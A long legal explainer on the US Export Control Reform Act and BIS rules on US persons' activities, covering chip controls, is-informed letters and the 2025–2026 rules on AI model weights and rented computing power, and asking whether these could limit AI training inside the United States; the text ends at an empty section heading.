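# Can US Export Control Law Limit AI Training at Home? The Export Control Reform Act's Power over US Persons' Activities

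## Export controls and the power over what Americans do

Export controls are laws that determine which goods, software and know-how may go to foreigners, and on what terms. In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of most weapons, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools and advanced chips. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides licence applications, investigates violations and writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), codified as chapter 58 of title 50 of the US Code.

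Most of this system regulates the movement of items, but Congress also told the President to control some of what Americans themselves do, even when no American product crosses a border. In 2022 Commerce used that power to restrict Americans' support for advanced Chinese chip factories. Whether the power could extend to training a large AI model inside the United States is a much harder question, and the answer depends on a few definitions.

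### How a licence requirement arises

Most American exports need no licence. According to guidance for companies and universities from BIS (2024), whether a particular export needs one depends on the item's control status, the destination, the end use and the end user. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and several lists of foreign parties, of which the Entity List is probably the best known. An exporter checks the product against the Commerce Control List and the customer against the lists of foreign parties. A product that could go to a hospital in Denmark without a licence may need one if the exporter knows that a missile programme will use it.

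The definition of "knows" that BIS quotes in the same guidance covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and BIS may infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. An exporter who needs a licence must apply and wait for a decision. BIS can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse, and for some destinations the regulations set a "presumption of denial".

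The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines exports, reexports and in-country transfers of an "item", which is a commodity, software or technology. Technology includes information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, so an emailed blueprint can count. An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, such as when a company in Texas sends chips to a buyer in Malaysia. If the buyer sends them on to Vietnam, that is a reexport. If the buyer sells them to another Malaysian firm, or keeps them and puts them to a new use, that is an in-country transfer, which the chapter defines as a change in end use or end user "within the same foreign country".

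Because that last definition includes the word "foreign", an in-country transfer can only happen abroad. A company in Texas that sells its chips to a company in Ohio does not make one, and neither does a company that switches its own chips in the United States from weather forecasting to AI training. BIS's glossary also has a looser term, "transfer", which includes domestic shipments, but the statute gives the President power over "in-country transfers" instead.

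The statutory definition of "export" includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected individual such as a refugee. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, an export-control glossary, the Commerce rules treat the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. So an engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a colleague from China on a work visa has exported it to China. Deemed exports are the closest that item controls come to governing what happens inside an American laboratory, and even these require a release to a foreign person.

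### Two powers in one section

The central provision is the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section, 50 U.S.C. 4812. Its first subsection has two halves, and both begin from the same command that the President "shall control". The first half covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether the person moving them is American or foreign. The second half covers "the activities of United States persons, wherever located", so long as they relate to one of six specific subjects:

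- nuclear explosive devices;
- missiles;
- chemical or biological weapons;
- whole plants for chemical weapons precursors, that is, complete factories for the ingredients;
- foreign maritime nuclear projects, such as reactors for another country's submarines;
- foreign military, security, or intelligence services.

In the 2018 text, the sixth subject covered only "foreign military intelligence services", the intelligence arms of foreign armed forces. In December 2022 Congress expanded it to cover foreign militaries, foreign security services and foreign intelligence services. The word "foreign" appears only in the last two of the six subjects, which leaves room for legal argument about how the list applies to domestic conduct.

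Congress went into more detail on the weapons subjects. The next section, 4813, directs the President to require a licence from any US person, anywhere, for activities that "may support" the design, development, production or use of the items in the first five entries. Commerce must refuse the licence if the activity would make a material contribution to one of them. Section 4813 does not cover the sixth entry, foreign militaries and intelligence services, so Commerce has had to set the details by regulation under the general grant in section 4812.

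For example, an American engineer living abroad might work for a local company that sends her to repair a Swiss machine tool in a missile factory. The machine contains no American parts or technology, and she works from the Swiss maker's manual. BIS has nothing to license under the first half of the section, because no item within its jurisdiction moves, but the repair itself can require a licence under the second half. BIS's standing rule on US persons, listed in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR) as *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, forbids unlicensed "support" for missile production in certain countries. Support includes any service or employment that she knows may assist that production. The same rule also requires licences for servicing certain chipmaking machines that are otherwise outside the regulations.

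The rule covered the engineer in that case because of her nationality, but it also covers people on other grounds. For the US-person controls, BIS counts citizens, permanent residents, protected individuals, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and "any person in the United States". That last phrase also appears in the statute's own definition, so BIS did not go beyond the statute by including it.

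Physical presence in the United States is therefore enough to make someone a US person. A French researcher on a work visa in San Francisco is a US person for as long as she stays in the country, but she is also a foreign person under the deemed-export definition. Her employer may need a licence to show her controlled source code, and she may need one herself before she does anything that helps a listed end use. Everyone working in an American data centre is a US person, whatever passport they hold, so any real dispute about AI training at home has to be about whether their work relates to one of the six subjects.

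### Letters and penalties

BIS usually changes its requirements by publishing a rule. It can also impose a requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which informs the company that it now needs a licence for specific transactions or activities.

BIS also sends other kinds of letter, which its 2024 guidance distinguishes. In a "supplier list" letter, for example, BIS names foreign parties that may be diverting goods to Russia, and in a "red flag" letter it warns a company that a particular customer may have broken the rules before. The recipient of either must check its customers more closely and resolve the doubt. An is-informed letter goes further by creating a licence requirement. It sets out which items or activities need a licence, how BIS will judge applications and how to file one. A recipient that goes ahead without a licence commits the same violation as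 someone who ignores a published rule. The requirement binds only the recipient, so a competitor without a letter can carry on unless a general rule already covers its conduct.

The procedure is quick. For US-person activities, the regulation in the eCFR requires the notice to come from the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration or at that official's direction. The notice can be oral if a signed written version follows within two working days. The threshold is also low, since the activity need only be one that "could involve" support for a listed end use or end user. No one else has to be told about the notice, and the public gets no chance to comment. The general prohibitions bind every US person even without a notice, so a company cannot assume that an activity is allowed because it hasn't received one.

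BIS has used such letters to act before completing its own rulemaking. In 2022 it wrote to chip companies before it published the broad October rule on chip exports to China. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reported a lawyer's view that the agency was increasingly using them to get ahead of its efforts to regulate emerging technologies. The letters can cover items that were not previously controlled. Congress plainly had something like this in mind for new technology. ECRA's provision on emerging and foundational technologies in the U.S. Code allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export".

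The statute supports some letters more clearly than others. Section 4813 expressly lets Commerce notify individual persons that they need a licence to export. It separately lets Commerce notify US persons that they need one for an activity, but that power refers to the kinds of movement, service and support in the weapons provision. The section has no equivalent sentence for support to foreign militaries or intelligence services, yet BIS's regulation provides for individual notices about foreign military intelligence. If a recipient challenged one, the government would probably rely on the general grant in section 4812 and on a catch-all in section 4813 for "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act. Those provisions may well be enough, but the power would have to be inferred from their general words, while a letter about a weapons programme could rely on the express power.

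The penalties are the same for breaching a rule, a licence or a letter. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, 50 U.S.C. 4819, a person who wilfully violates the Act or the regulations faces a criminal fine of up to $1,000,000, and an individual also faces up to 20 years in prison. Attempting, conspiring in or aiding a violation is also an offence. Commerce can impose civil penalties too, after notice and the opportunity for an agency hearing. The statutory maximum for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the underlying transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have raised the fixed sum to $374,474, the figure now in the eCFR. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports that the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment, so the 2025 figure still applies.

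A penalty of a few hundred thousand dollars is close to nothing for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The alternative measure might produce a far larger penalty, though it is unclear what the "transaction" would be when a company trains a model for itself. The other sanctions are more serious. Commerce can revoke a violator's licences and ban it from exporting controlled items. After a criminal conviction for breaching a control under section 4812, the violator also forfeits property that it used "in any manner" to commit the violation. If the control were valid, that phrase, read literally, could cover the chips used for an unlawful training run.

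### What a limit on training would have to do

A frontier training run produces one of the most capable AI models. Engineers start with an architecture, a mathematical structure of adjustable numbers, and pass an enormous quantity of data through it on many thousands of chips over weeks or months. Software keeps adjusting the numbers to improve the model's outputs, and the final numbers are the model weights. A 2025 Commerce rule set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 computing operations in training, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains, and BIS believed at the time that no existing model met the rule's criteria. Commerce never enforced the rule and has since moved to rescind it. The rule required a licence to export finished weights, but a limit on training has to take effect earlier. The government would have to forbid the run or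 require a licence for it, before it begins or while it is under way, when there are no finished weights to export.

It is hard to find anything like this in ordinary export control practice. Exports, reexports and in-country transfers all put an item in foreign hands or into use in a foreign country. A deemed export requires a foreign recipient. The engineer in the missile factory moves no American item, but she helps a foreign weapons programme. Even Commerce's newest control on computing power, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), applies only if the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

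Suppose an American company trains a model in its own data centre in Virginia, with no foreign customer and no foreign nationals on the project, and keeps the weights in the building. Commerce has nothing to license under the first half of section 4812(a), because the company has not exported, reexported or transferred anything. The second half applies to the people involved, since they are all US persons and it covers their activities "wherever located". It remains unclear whether training a model with no foreign recipient can be an activity "relating to" a weapon or a foreign military, security or intelligence service.

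## The standing rule on weapons and foreign military intelligence

BIS exercises its power over what Americans do mainly through one regulation, 15 CFR 744.6. The regulation is much older than ECRA, and its successive versions are probably the best evidence of how the government has understood an activity "relating to" a weapon or a foreign agency. Since 1991 BIS has greatly loosened the connection it requires between an American's work and the weapon, but the work must still be connected to a weapon or a foreign agency of a listed kind.

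### The rule before ECRA

The rule began as part of the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which the administration of George H. W. Bush launched in 1990 to stop Americans from helping other countries build missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Ordinary export controls did not stop a weapons programme from hiring an American chemist, or paying an American broker to find it European equipment, if it imported nothing from the United States. Commerce restricted such activities in August 1991. According to BIS's July 2024 proposal to expand the rule, the original restrictions covered even transportation, and Executive Order 12938 of November 1994 directed BIS to continue them.

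Until 2018, Commerce had to rely on several laws for its legal authority. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in 2001, and from then on presidents kept the export regulations in force by declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and renewing it every year. IEEPA requires a threat that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. ECRA gave the rule a permanent basis that does not depend on an emergency. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) rewrote the rule, it still cited older laws beside ECRA, including the Export Administration Act, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 and IEEPA, along with executive orders and annual notices.

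In the 2011 Code of Federal Regulations, *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* had separate provisions for exports and for "other activities unrelated to exports". Under the export provisions, a US person could not export an item she knew would go into a nuclear weapon in a country of nuclear concern (Country Group D:2), a missile in a country of missile concern (D:4), or a chemical or biological weapon anywhere. She also could not finance or otherwise help with someone else's unlicensed shipment of that kind.

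The other provisions applied even when a US person exported nothing. She needed a licence for any contract, service or employment that she knew would "directly assist" missile work in a D:4 country, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. She also needed one to help design or build a whole plant for chemical weapons precursors, unless the plant was in a country belonging to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological materials.

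The provision on direct assistance did not mention nuclear weapons, probably because the Energy Department already regulated much of the American help to foreign nuclear programmes. The word "directly" also narrowed the provision. An American who kept the accounts at a missile factory could argue that her work helped the company directly but its missile production only indirectly.

### The January 2021 rewrite

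BIS published a new version of the rule on 15 January 2021, and it took effect that March. ECRA exempts such rules from the usual requirement of advance public comment, so BIS invited comments only after publishing it.

Removing the word "directly" probably had the widest consequences. BIS noted that ECRA authorises controls on activities that "may support" a weapons programme, and it replaced "will directly assist" with a new defined term, "support". BIS explained the new test as knowledge that an activity "will support" the programme, but the definition it adopted is looser and covers work that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the programme. A defendant could raise that mismatch in their defence, but the definition is the operative text, and BIS has not changed it.

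BIS also corrected a drafting problem. The regulations define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, so a weapons end use had to involve all six before the word "use" could trigger a licence requirement. An American who only repaired a foreign missile might therefore have escaped that part of the rule. BIS now lists the activities separately, and any one of them is enough. The new prohibition on chemical and biological weapons also omits the word "stockpiling", which was in the 2011 text and which BIS kept in its parallel rule on exports.

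The old export provisions used "export" and "reexport", terms from the system of item controls. BIS replaced them with "shipping" and "transmitting" to make clear that the rule covers foreign-made goods outside the agency's ordinary jurisdiction. BIS also extended the nuclear prohibition from a list of countries of concern to all countries except those on an exempt list, and added Cuba to the missile prohibition.

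The other large change was a new prohibition on supporting foreign military intelligence, which the licensing command in section 4813 does not mention. BIS acknowledged the omission and relied on the general grant in section 4812 and the catch-all in section 4813. So BIS has already used the catch-all to create a US-person control that Congress authorised only in general terms. If the government wanted to stretch the power further, its lawyers would presumably cite the 2021 rule as precedent, although that rule at least concerned a subject that section 4812 names.

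BIS did not expect the changes to affect many people. It estimated that the whole package, which also tightened some export controls, would produce no more than 40 extra licence applications a year.

### The five prohibitions

The table lists the prohibitions in paragraph (b) and the standards BIS uses to review applications, as they appeared in the eCFR in August 2026.

| A US person may not support, without a licence | Where the prohibition applies | How BIS reviews applications |
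|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | In or by any country outside supplement no. 3 to part 744, a list made up mostly of US allies | Refusal if the support would make a material contribution |
| Missiles | In or by a country in Country Group D:4 (missile concern) or E:2 (unilateral US embargo) | Refusal if the support would make a material contribution |
| Chemical or biological weapons | In or by "any country or destination worldwide" | Refusal if the support would make a material contribution |
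| Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors | In or by countries outside the Australia Group (Country Group A:3) | Refusal if the support would make a material contribution |
| Military-intelligence end uses and end users | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and countries in Country Groups E:1 (supporters of terrorism) or E:2 | Presumption of denial |

For each kind of weapon, the prohibition covers every stage from design through production and operation to repair. The phrase "in or by" means that it can also cover work a country does outside its borders. If Iran ran part of its missile programme from an office in Malaysia, the work would still be missile development by Iran.

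The missile countries are not all adversaries of the United States. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don’t Forget Expansion Under U.S. Export Controls of Restrictions on U.S. Persons* (2021) listed Israel, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates alongside China, Iran and Russia. Section 744.6 refers to a list in another part of the regulations, so BIS can change the list without amending the section. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that BIS removed the Emirates from the list, known as D:4, in July 2026 as part of a broader easing of controls on exports there. The missile prohibition in section 744.6 therefore no longer applies to Emirati programmes, although State Department rules may still apply.

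The prohibition on chemical and biological weapons is the only one with no geographic limit. The other weapons prohibitions all depend on a list of countries. Read literally, the wording of the chemical and biological weapons prohibition could include the United States, which matters for AI because some fears about frontier models concern biological weapons.

The prohibition on supporting military intelligence defines a "military-intelligence end user" as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named examples in the 2021 rule, including Russia's GRU, North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The definition is narrow enough to exclude China's Ministry of State Security, which is a civilian spy agency, and ordinary infantry brigades.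 The original rule applied to China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in groups E:1 and E:2, and BIS later added Burma, Cambodia and Belarus.

"Military-intelligence end use" is also a technical term, meaning work on military items, such as developing or repairing them, where the items are intended to support one of those organisations. Software that translates intercepted phone calls might not be a military item, but an American who wrote it for the GRU would still need a licence, because the prohibition separately covers support for the organisation itself.

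Section 744.6 has no prohibition on Americans' support for foreign maritime nuclear projects. Congress told the President to control Americans' activities relating to such projects, and section 4813 directs Commerce to require licences for those activities. BIS does control exports of items for the projects, and in its 2024 proposal it expected to cover Americans' support for them in a separate rule. So the regulation does not use all the power Congress has given, even where the statute is mandatory.

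### What counts as support

Paragraph (b)(6) defines support as any of four things:

- shipping or transmitting an item from one foreign country to another;
- transferring an item within a foreign country;
- facilitating such a shipment, transmission or transfer;
- performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist or benefit a listed end use or end user.

The provisions on moving goods apply to items not subject to the EAR, such as a German pump with no American content. For goods subject to the EAR, BIS has separate end-use rules that cover the export itself. A US person "supports" missile production if she arranges to ship the German pump from Hamburg to a Pakistani missile factory, knowing where it will end up, or if she moves it between two warehouses in Pakistan for the same purpose. A shipment from Texas to Ohio does not count as support because each provision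 requires movement between or within foreign countries.

The provision on contracts, services and employment has no such limit, so a person can breach it without leaving the United States. BIS attached a non-exhaustive list of examples from ECRA's section on unlawful acts, including buying, storing, using, selling, servicing and financing. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner gives the example of financing for a Chinese military-intelligence user, which requires a licence even if the deal involves no items subject to US export controls.

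Everyone who works on an AI training run is performing a service or doing a job, so this part of the definition would hardly stop the rule from applying to them. Under the 2011 text, the government would also have had to show that their work directly assisted a weapons programme, which would be very hard for a general-purpose model. Now it would have to show only that they knew the work may assist or benefit one. The rule puts almost no other limit on the kind of work it covers, so most of the argument would be about whether there is a programme, whose it is, and where.

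The treatment of open research is less clear. Published information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share, are generally not subject to the EAR. But the definition of support is aimed at items outside the EAR, so read literally, it could cover a published paper. In its 2024 proposal, BIS said it was "longstanding policy" that US-person restrictions do not apply to published or fundamental-research material, and proposed adding this to the definition. The current regulation expressly excludes such material only from the chip-factory controls in paragraph (c)(2). A university laboratory that publishes its work can rely on BIS's stated policy, but the general rule does not state the exclusion as clearly.

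### What a person has to know

Section 744.6 penalises only knowing involvement. The regulations' usual definition of knowledge, in section 772.1, applies, so being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. The definition treats "know" and "reason to know" as variants of the same term. BIS still uses this definition for new controls, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the agency's November 2026 rule on data centres incorporates it.

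Someone who ships a foreign item must know that it "will be used" for a listed purpose, but someone who performs a service need only know that it "may" assist a listed programme. Under the definition of knowledge, it is enough that she is aware of a high probability that her work may assist one, which is a very low threshold.

Suppose a client asks an American logistics manager in Singapore to arrange repairs to a Japanese camera system. The delivery address turns out to be a GRU facility, and she decides not to ask more questions. BIS would have to prove that she was a US person, that she performed the service, and that she knew it may assist or benefit the GRU. It could infer that knowledge from her decision not to ask, and it would not have to show that the repairs helped the GRU with any particular operation.

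Every chemistry lecturer knows that a student may one day make a weapon, and every developer of a capable AI model knows that a user may try to. On the loosest reading of the rule, this general awareness means that both know their work "may assist" a chemical weapons programme. BIS does not seem to have understood its rule that way, because it estimated only 40 extra applications a year, and under the loosest reading thousands of universities and software companies would have needed licences. The more natural reading is that a person must know of some actual or expected programme that her work may assist. But the regulation doesn't quite say so, and an agency that wanted the broader reading could at least argue for it.

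### Other agencies and the decision on a licence

Paragraph (a) prevents section 744.6 from duplicating other federal controls. A US person needs a BIS licence only if no other department already requires a licence for the activity or prohibits it. BIS gives three main examples:

- the Energy Department controls assistance to foreign atomic energy activities, under 10 CFR part 810;
- the State Department controls "defence services", such as training foreign troops or helping foreigners with weapons, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR);
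- the Treasury Department administers economic sanctions.

These exclusions remove much of what one might expect the rule to cover. If an American designs a missile for a foreign government, she is probably providing a defence service, which the State Department would license or forbid. It is less clear whether an engineer who repairs a Swiss machine tool in a missile factory is assisting with a weapon under the State Department's rules, and BIS's rule would apply only if she is not. BIS's rule therefore matters most for help that is one step removed from the weapon, such as finance, brokering, and work on civilian equipment.

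The exclusion comes partly from Congress. Under section 4813, Commerce must require licences except to the extent that another department's statute or regulation authorises the activity. BIS's version also excludes activities that another department prohibits outright. A person with a BIS licence to support a foreign programme can still go to prison if the support is a crime under another statute.

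For the weapons prohibitions, paragraph (e) repeats the statute's "material contribution" test, so BIS must look at the effect of the particular activity. Repairing the air conditioning in a missile factory's canteen might not be a material contribution, even if the repair company knows the work benefits the people who make the missiles. For military intelligence, BIS starts from a presumption of denial, which the applicant must overcome even if the help would be trivial.

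Licence exceptions, the standing permissions that let many exports go ahead without an application, do not apply to the weapons prohibitions. But the rule lets US government employees and some contractors support foreign military intelligence as part of their official duties if the work is part of a lawful government programme. Without that provision, a Pentagon official working with Cambodian military intelligence on an approved programme might need a licence from the Commerce Department.

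### Foreign militaries, police and intelligence services

The December 2022 amendment gave BIS more power over help to foreign governments by adding two words to the statute. According to the U.S. Code, section 5589(b) of Public Law 117-263 changed "foreign military intelligence services" to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". The phrase now covers whole armed forces, police and internal security forces, and civilian spy agencies, not just military intelligence services.

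BIS proposed to use the new power in July 2024. It would have replaced the prohibition on supporting military intelligence with three broader ones:

- Support for "military end users" of Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries would need a licence. These would include regular armed forces, as well as mercenaries and irregular forces.
- So would support for "military-production activity" in those countries, or activity whose products were going there. An American who helped an electronics company in one of them develop certain advanced chips for its armed forces would have needed a licence.
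- Support for "intelligence end users" would need a licence for 45 countries, including Egypt, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam as well as China and Russia. This category would include civilian agencies and private companies that perform intelligence functions for them.

BIS's examples show how much ordinary work these prohibitions would have covered. An American would have needed a licence to do basic repairs on a listed military's civilian equipment, or to provide an intelligence agency with IT services for "ordinary business activities". A company that ran the agency's payroll system without a licence could therefore have breached the rule.

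To limit the burden, BIS excluded clerical work, legal advice, work for the US government and activities with published information from its revised definition of support. For the new military and intelligence prohibitions, it also excluded the routine business of shipping lines and other common carriers. It did not extend that exclusion to weapons of mass destruction, because the 1991 rule had restricted transportation for weapons programmes from the beginning. BIS also said that a person with State Department authorisation for a defence service would not need a second licence for activities required by that service. It estimated the extra paperwork at about 150 submissions a year.

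A companion proposal dealt with foreign police and other security forces. King & Spalding's *The US Departments of Commerce and State Issue Proposed Rules* describes new controls on certain facial recognition systems for every destination except close allies. BIS also connected additions to the Entity List with the protection of human rights in this proposal, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Proposes Security Changes*. The power over Americans' activities had begun with nerve gas and missiles, so this was a considerable change of purpose. It suggests that BIS saw ECRA as a general tool of foreign policy, though each proposed control still involved a foreign user.

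In explaining the main proposal, BIS also described its authority more confidently than it had in 2021. It said section 4813(d) directs Commerce to require licences for all the activities listed in section 4812, including those involving foreign military and intelligence services. In 2021 it had conceded that the section did not specifically cover foreign military intelligence. That reading fits the statute better, because Congress changed section 4812 in 2022 without adding foreign services to the list in section 4813(d). The general grant and the catch-all may well support the proposed controls anyway, but it is odd that BIS did not repeat its more careful 2021 argument.

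BIS took comments until 27 September 2024. The law firm Sidley's *US Department of Commerce Proposes Expansive New US Person Controls* (2024) had already warned that checking customers against the Entity List would not be enough. Some restricted users would appear on no list, so a company would have to investigate what each customer did and whether its own work amounted to support. BIS had partly addressed this concern for companies that assist foreign militaries without being part of them. The prohibition on supporting military end users would have covered these companies only if BIS had named them on the Entity List. For armies, intelligence agencies and their contractors, though, the restrictions would depend on the customer's actual role.

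The proposal was still not in force in August 2026. The eCFR text from that month contains the old prohibition on military intelligence, with its short list of countries, and BIS had last amended the section in January 2025. The November 2026 data centre rule that the National Law Review describes also uses section number 744.24, which the proposal had reserved for intelligence end users. BIS could still adopt the proposal under a different number, but it does not seem to be following the 2024 plan.

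The regulation therefore covers much less than the statute allows. For example, Congress has given the President power to control an American company's maintenance of civilian trucks for a Chinese army unit with no intelligence role, but section 744.6 has no general prohibition on that work. BIS could not easily restrict it with an is-informed letter under the section, since paragraph (c)(1) ties those letters to the end uses and end users in paragraph (b). BIS would probably have to amend the regulation, which ECRA lets it do quickly and without advance comment.

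BIS had already used the existing weapons prohibitions more aggressively. In October 2022, it informed all US persons at once that certain work for advanced Chinese chip factories "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction and therefore needed a licence.

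## The 2022 rule against Americans supporting Chinese chip factories

The chip rule that BIS released on 7 October 2022 mostly controlled items. It restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them and machines for making advanced chips, and it tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Under these controls alone, a Chinese factory could still buy a Dutch or Japanese machine with too little American content to fall under the EAR, and have Americans install and repair it. BIS closed this gap by adding paragraph (c)(2) to section 744.6. The paragraph took effect on 12 October and treats the Americans' work as possible support for weapons of mass destruction.

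### A notice to every US person

Until then, section 744.6 had generally depended on what each American knew about a weapons programme or intelligence service. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in the preamble to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) why it thought this was no longer enough in China. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government tries to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector. Suppliers therefore have trouble telling which products are for the armed forces, and those who cannot tell usually do not "know" enough to need a licence.

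BIS avoided this problem by using its power to inform, which it could exercise through the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as well as by private letter. The new paragraph was in effect an is-informed letter from BIS to every US person, "hereby informing" them that certain work for Chinese chip factories needed a licence because it "could involve" support for weapons programmes.

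The notice moved the judgement about weapons from the individual to the agency. For the requirement to apply, an American engineer usually still has to know some facts about the factory, but she need not know anything about a weapon. It applies even if every chip she has seen there went into a phone. In BIS's words, it applies "even when the precise end use of such items cannot be determined".

BIS probably based the rule on concerns about weapons of mass destruction because it had few alternatives. Much of the preamble discusses other dangers, such as electronic warfare, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens, but Congress did not add foreign armed forces to the statute's list of subjects until two months after the rule. The current text in the eCFR still relies only on weapons of mass destruction, although BIS could now try to justify much of it as a control on support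 for a foreign military.

### From chips to weapons

BIS's reasoning had four steps:

1. Chipmaking equipment lets a factory produce advanced chips.
2. Advanced chips make faster supercomputers and better AI systems possible.
3. Weapons designers use supercomputers to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles, and armed forces use them for planning, logistics and intelligence.
4. Because of military-civil fusion, advanced chips from any Chinese factory could end up in those computers, or in the weapons themselves.

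Nobody seriously disputes the first step. To support the second step, BIS cited its own August 2022 finding about gate-all-around transistors, a new design for the most advanced chips. It had found that they allow chips to run 50 per cent faster than an older technology and are naturally resistant to radiation, which is useful in military satellites.

BIS had evidence about particular machines for the third step. In February 2015 it had put four Chinese organisations on the Entity List over two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2. China's National University of Defense Technology had built them with American processors and circuit boards, and BIS said they were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". BIS did not publish the intelligence behind that belief, but the finding was specific and came seven years before the rule it was used to justify. BIS also pointed to five organisations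 it had listed in 2019 for work on very fast computers and ties to the military, and to seven more it had listed in April 2021. The finding about those seven is vaguer, since BIS said they supported China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes.

The preamble also quotes the US intelligence agencies' 2021 forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The forecast is good evidence that China's weapons programme is growing, but it is not evidence of where the programme gets its chips.

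BIS mostly asserted the fourth step. It described China's policy of military-civil fusion and said China was making advanced chips for weapons systems. But it did not identify a factory whose chips had gone to a nuclear or missile programme, or estimate how much of any factory's output might go to one. Phytium, one of the organisations listed in 2021, develops chips, but BIS did not say who manufactured them.

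The TianHe case doesn't fill this gap, because those computers ran on American processors. At most, it supports a prediction that China's weapons laboratories would turn to Chinese chips once cut off from American ones. Common sense makes that seem quite likely to me, and BIS said it was worried about China's ability to produce such chips "indigenously". But a prediction about the whole industry gives little reason to think that any particular repair in any particular factory will help someone build a bomb.

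## Commerce rules on AI training and rented computing power, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, BIS required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, warned Americans about helping certain foreign parties to train models, and restricted foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. These measures were narrower than another option BIS had after 2022, which was to send every US person a notice about AI, similar to its earlier notice, saying that any work on training models for Chinese companies needed a licence.

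| Measure | What needs a licence | Whom it binds | The foreign party |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, control on weights (January 2025; never enforced; rescinded November 2026) | Exporting, reexporting or transferring the weights of the most advanced closed models | Anyone who moves the weights, American or foreign | Any recipient, in any country |
| Policy statement on AI training (May 2025) | Supplying chips or working for a training run, with knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use | Suppliers and holders of chips; for other work, US persons | A party with its headquarters in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau |
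| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Supplying or switching advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents out large amounts of computing power to certain companies | Chip suppliers and data centre operators, American or foreign | A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau |

### Model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly dealt with advanced chips, but it also contained the first American export control aimed at model weights. BIS added an entry for the weights to the Commerce Control List under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, the code exporters use to look up the controls that apply. The entry covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

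The control did not cover weights that a developer published for anyone to download, which fits the EAR's general exclusion of published information. Oddly, this meant a company needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but not to publish them for the whole world.

The control otherwise applied to exports, reexports and in-country transfers to any end user in any destination, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) also lists a "foreign direct product" rule for weights. Under such rules, BIS claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods because their makers used American technology or equipment, so the control could also apply to models that foreign companies trained outside the United States.

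The rule did not require a licence for training. BIS used the amount of computation only to decide which finished weights to control. A company in Virginia could have trained a model with ten times the threshold amount of computation, copied the weights to a second data centre in Ohio and run the model there without a licence, as long as the weights stayed in the country and no foreign person received them.

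The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that companies generally had until 15 May to comply. BIS announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, told the agency not to enforce it in the meantime.

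The promise not to enforce had limits. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes June 2026 BIS guidance confirming that exporters still needed licences to supply advanced chips to those companies anywhere in the world. That requirement survived because it predated the Diffusion Rule. No earlier requirement covered weights, which were first controlled in 2025.

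BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rescission also removed ECCN 4E091, the Commerce Control List's dedicated entry for the weights of advanced models, and the foreign direct product rule for weights. BIS can still act by letter, and the government sent an export control letter to the AI company Anthropic in June 2026.

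### When helping to train a model needs a licence

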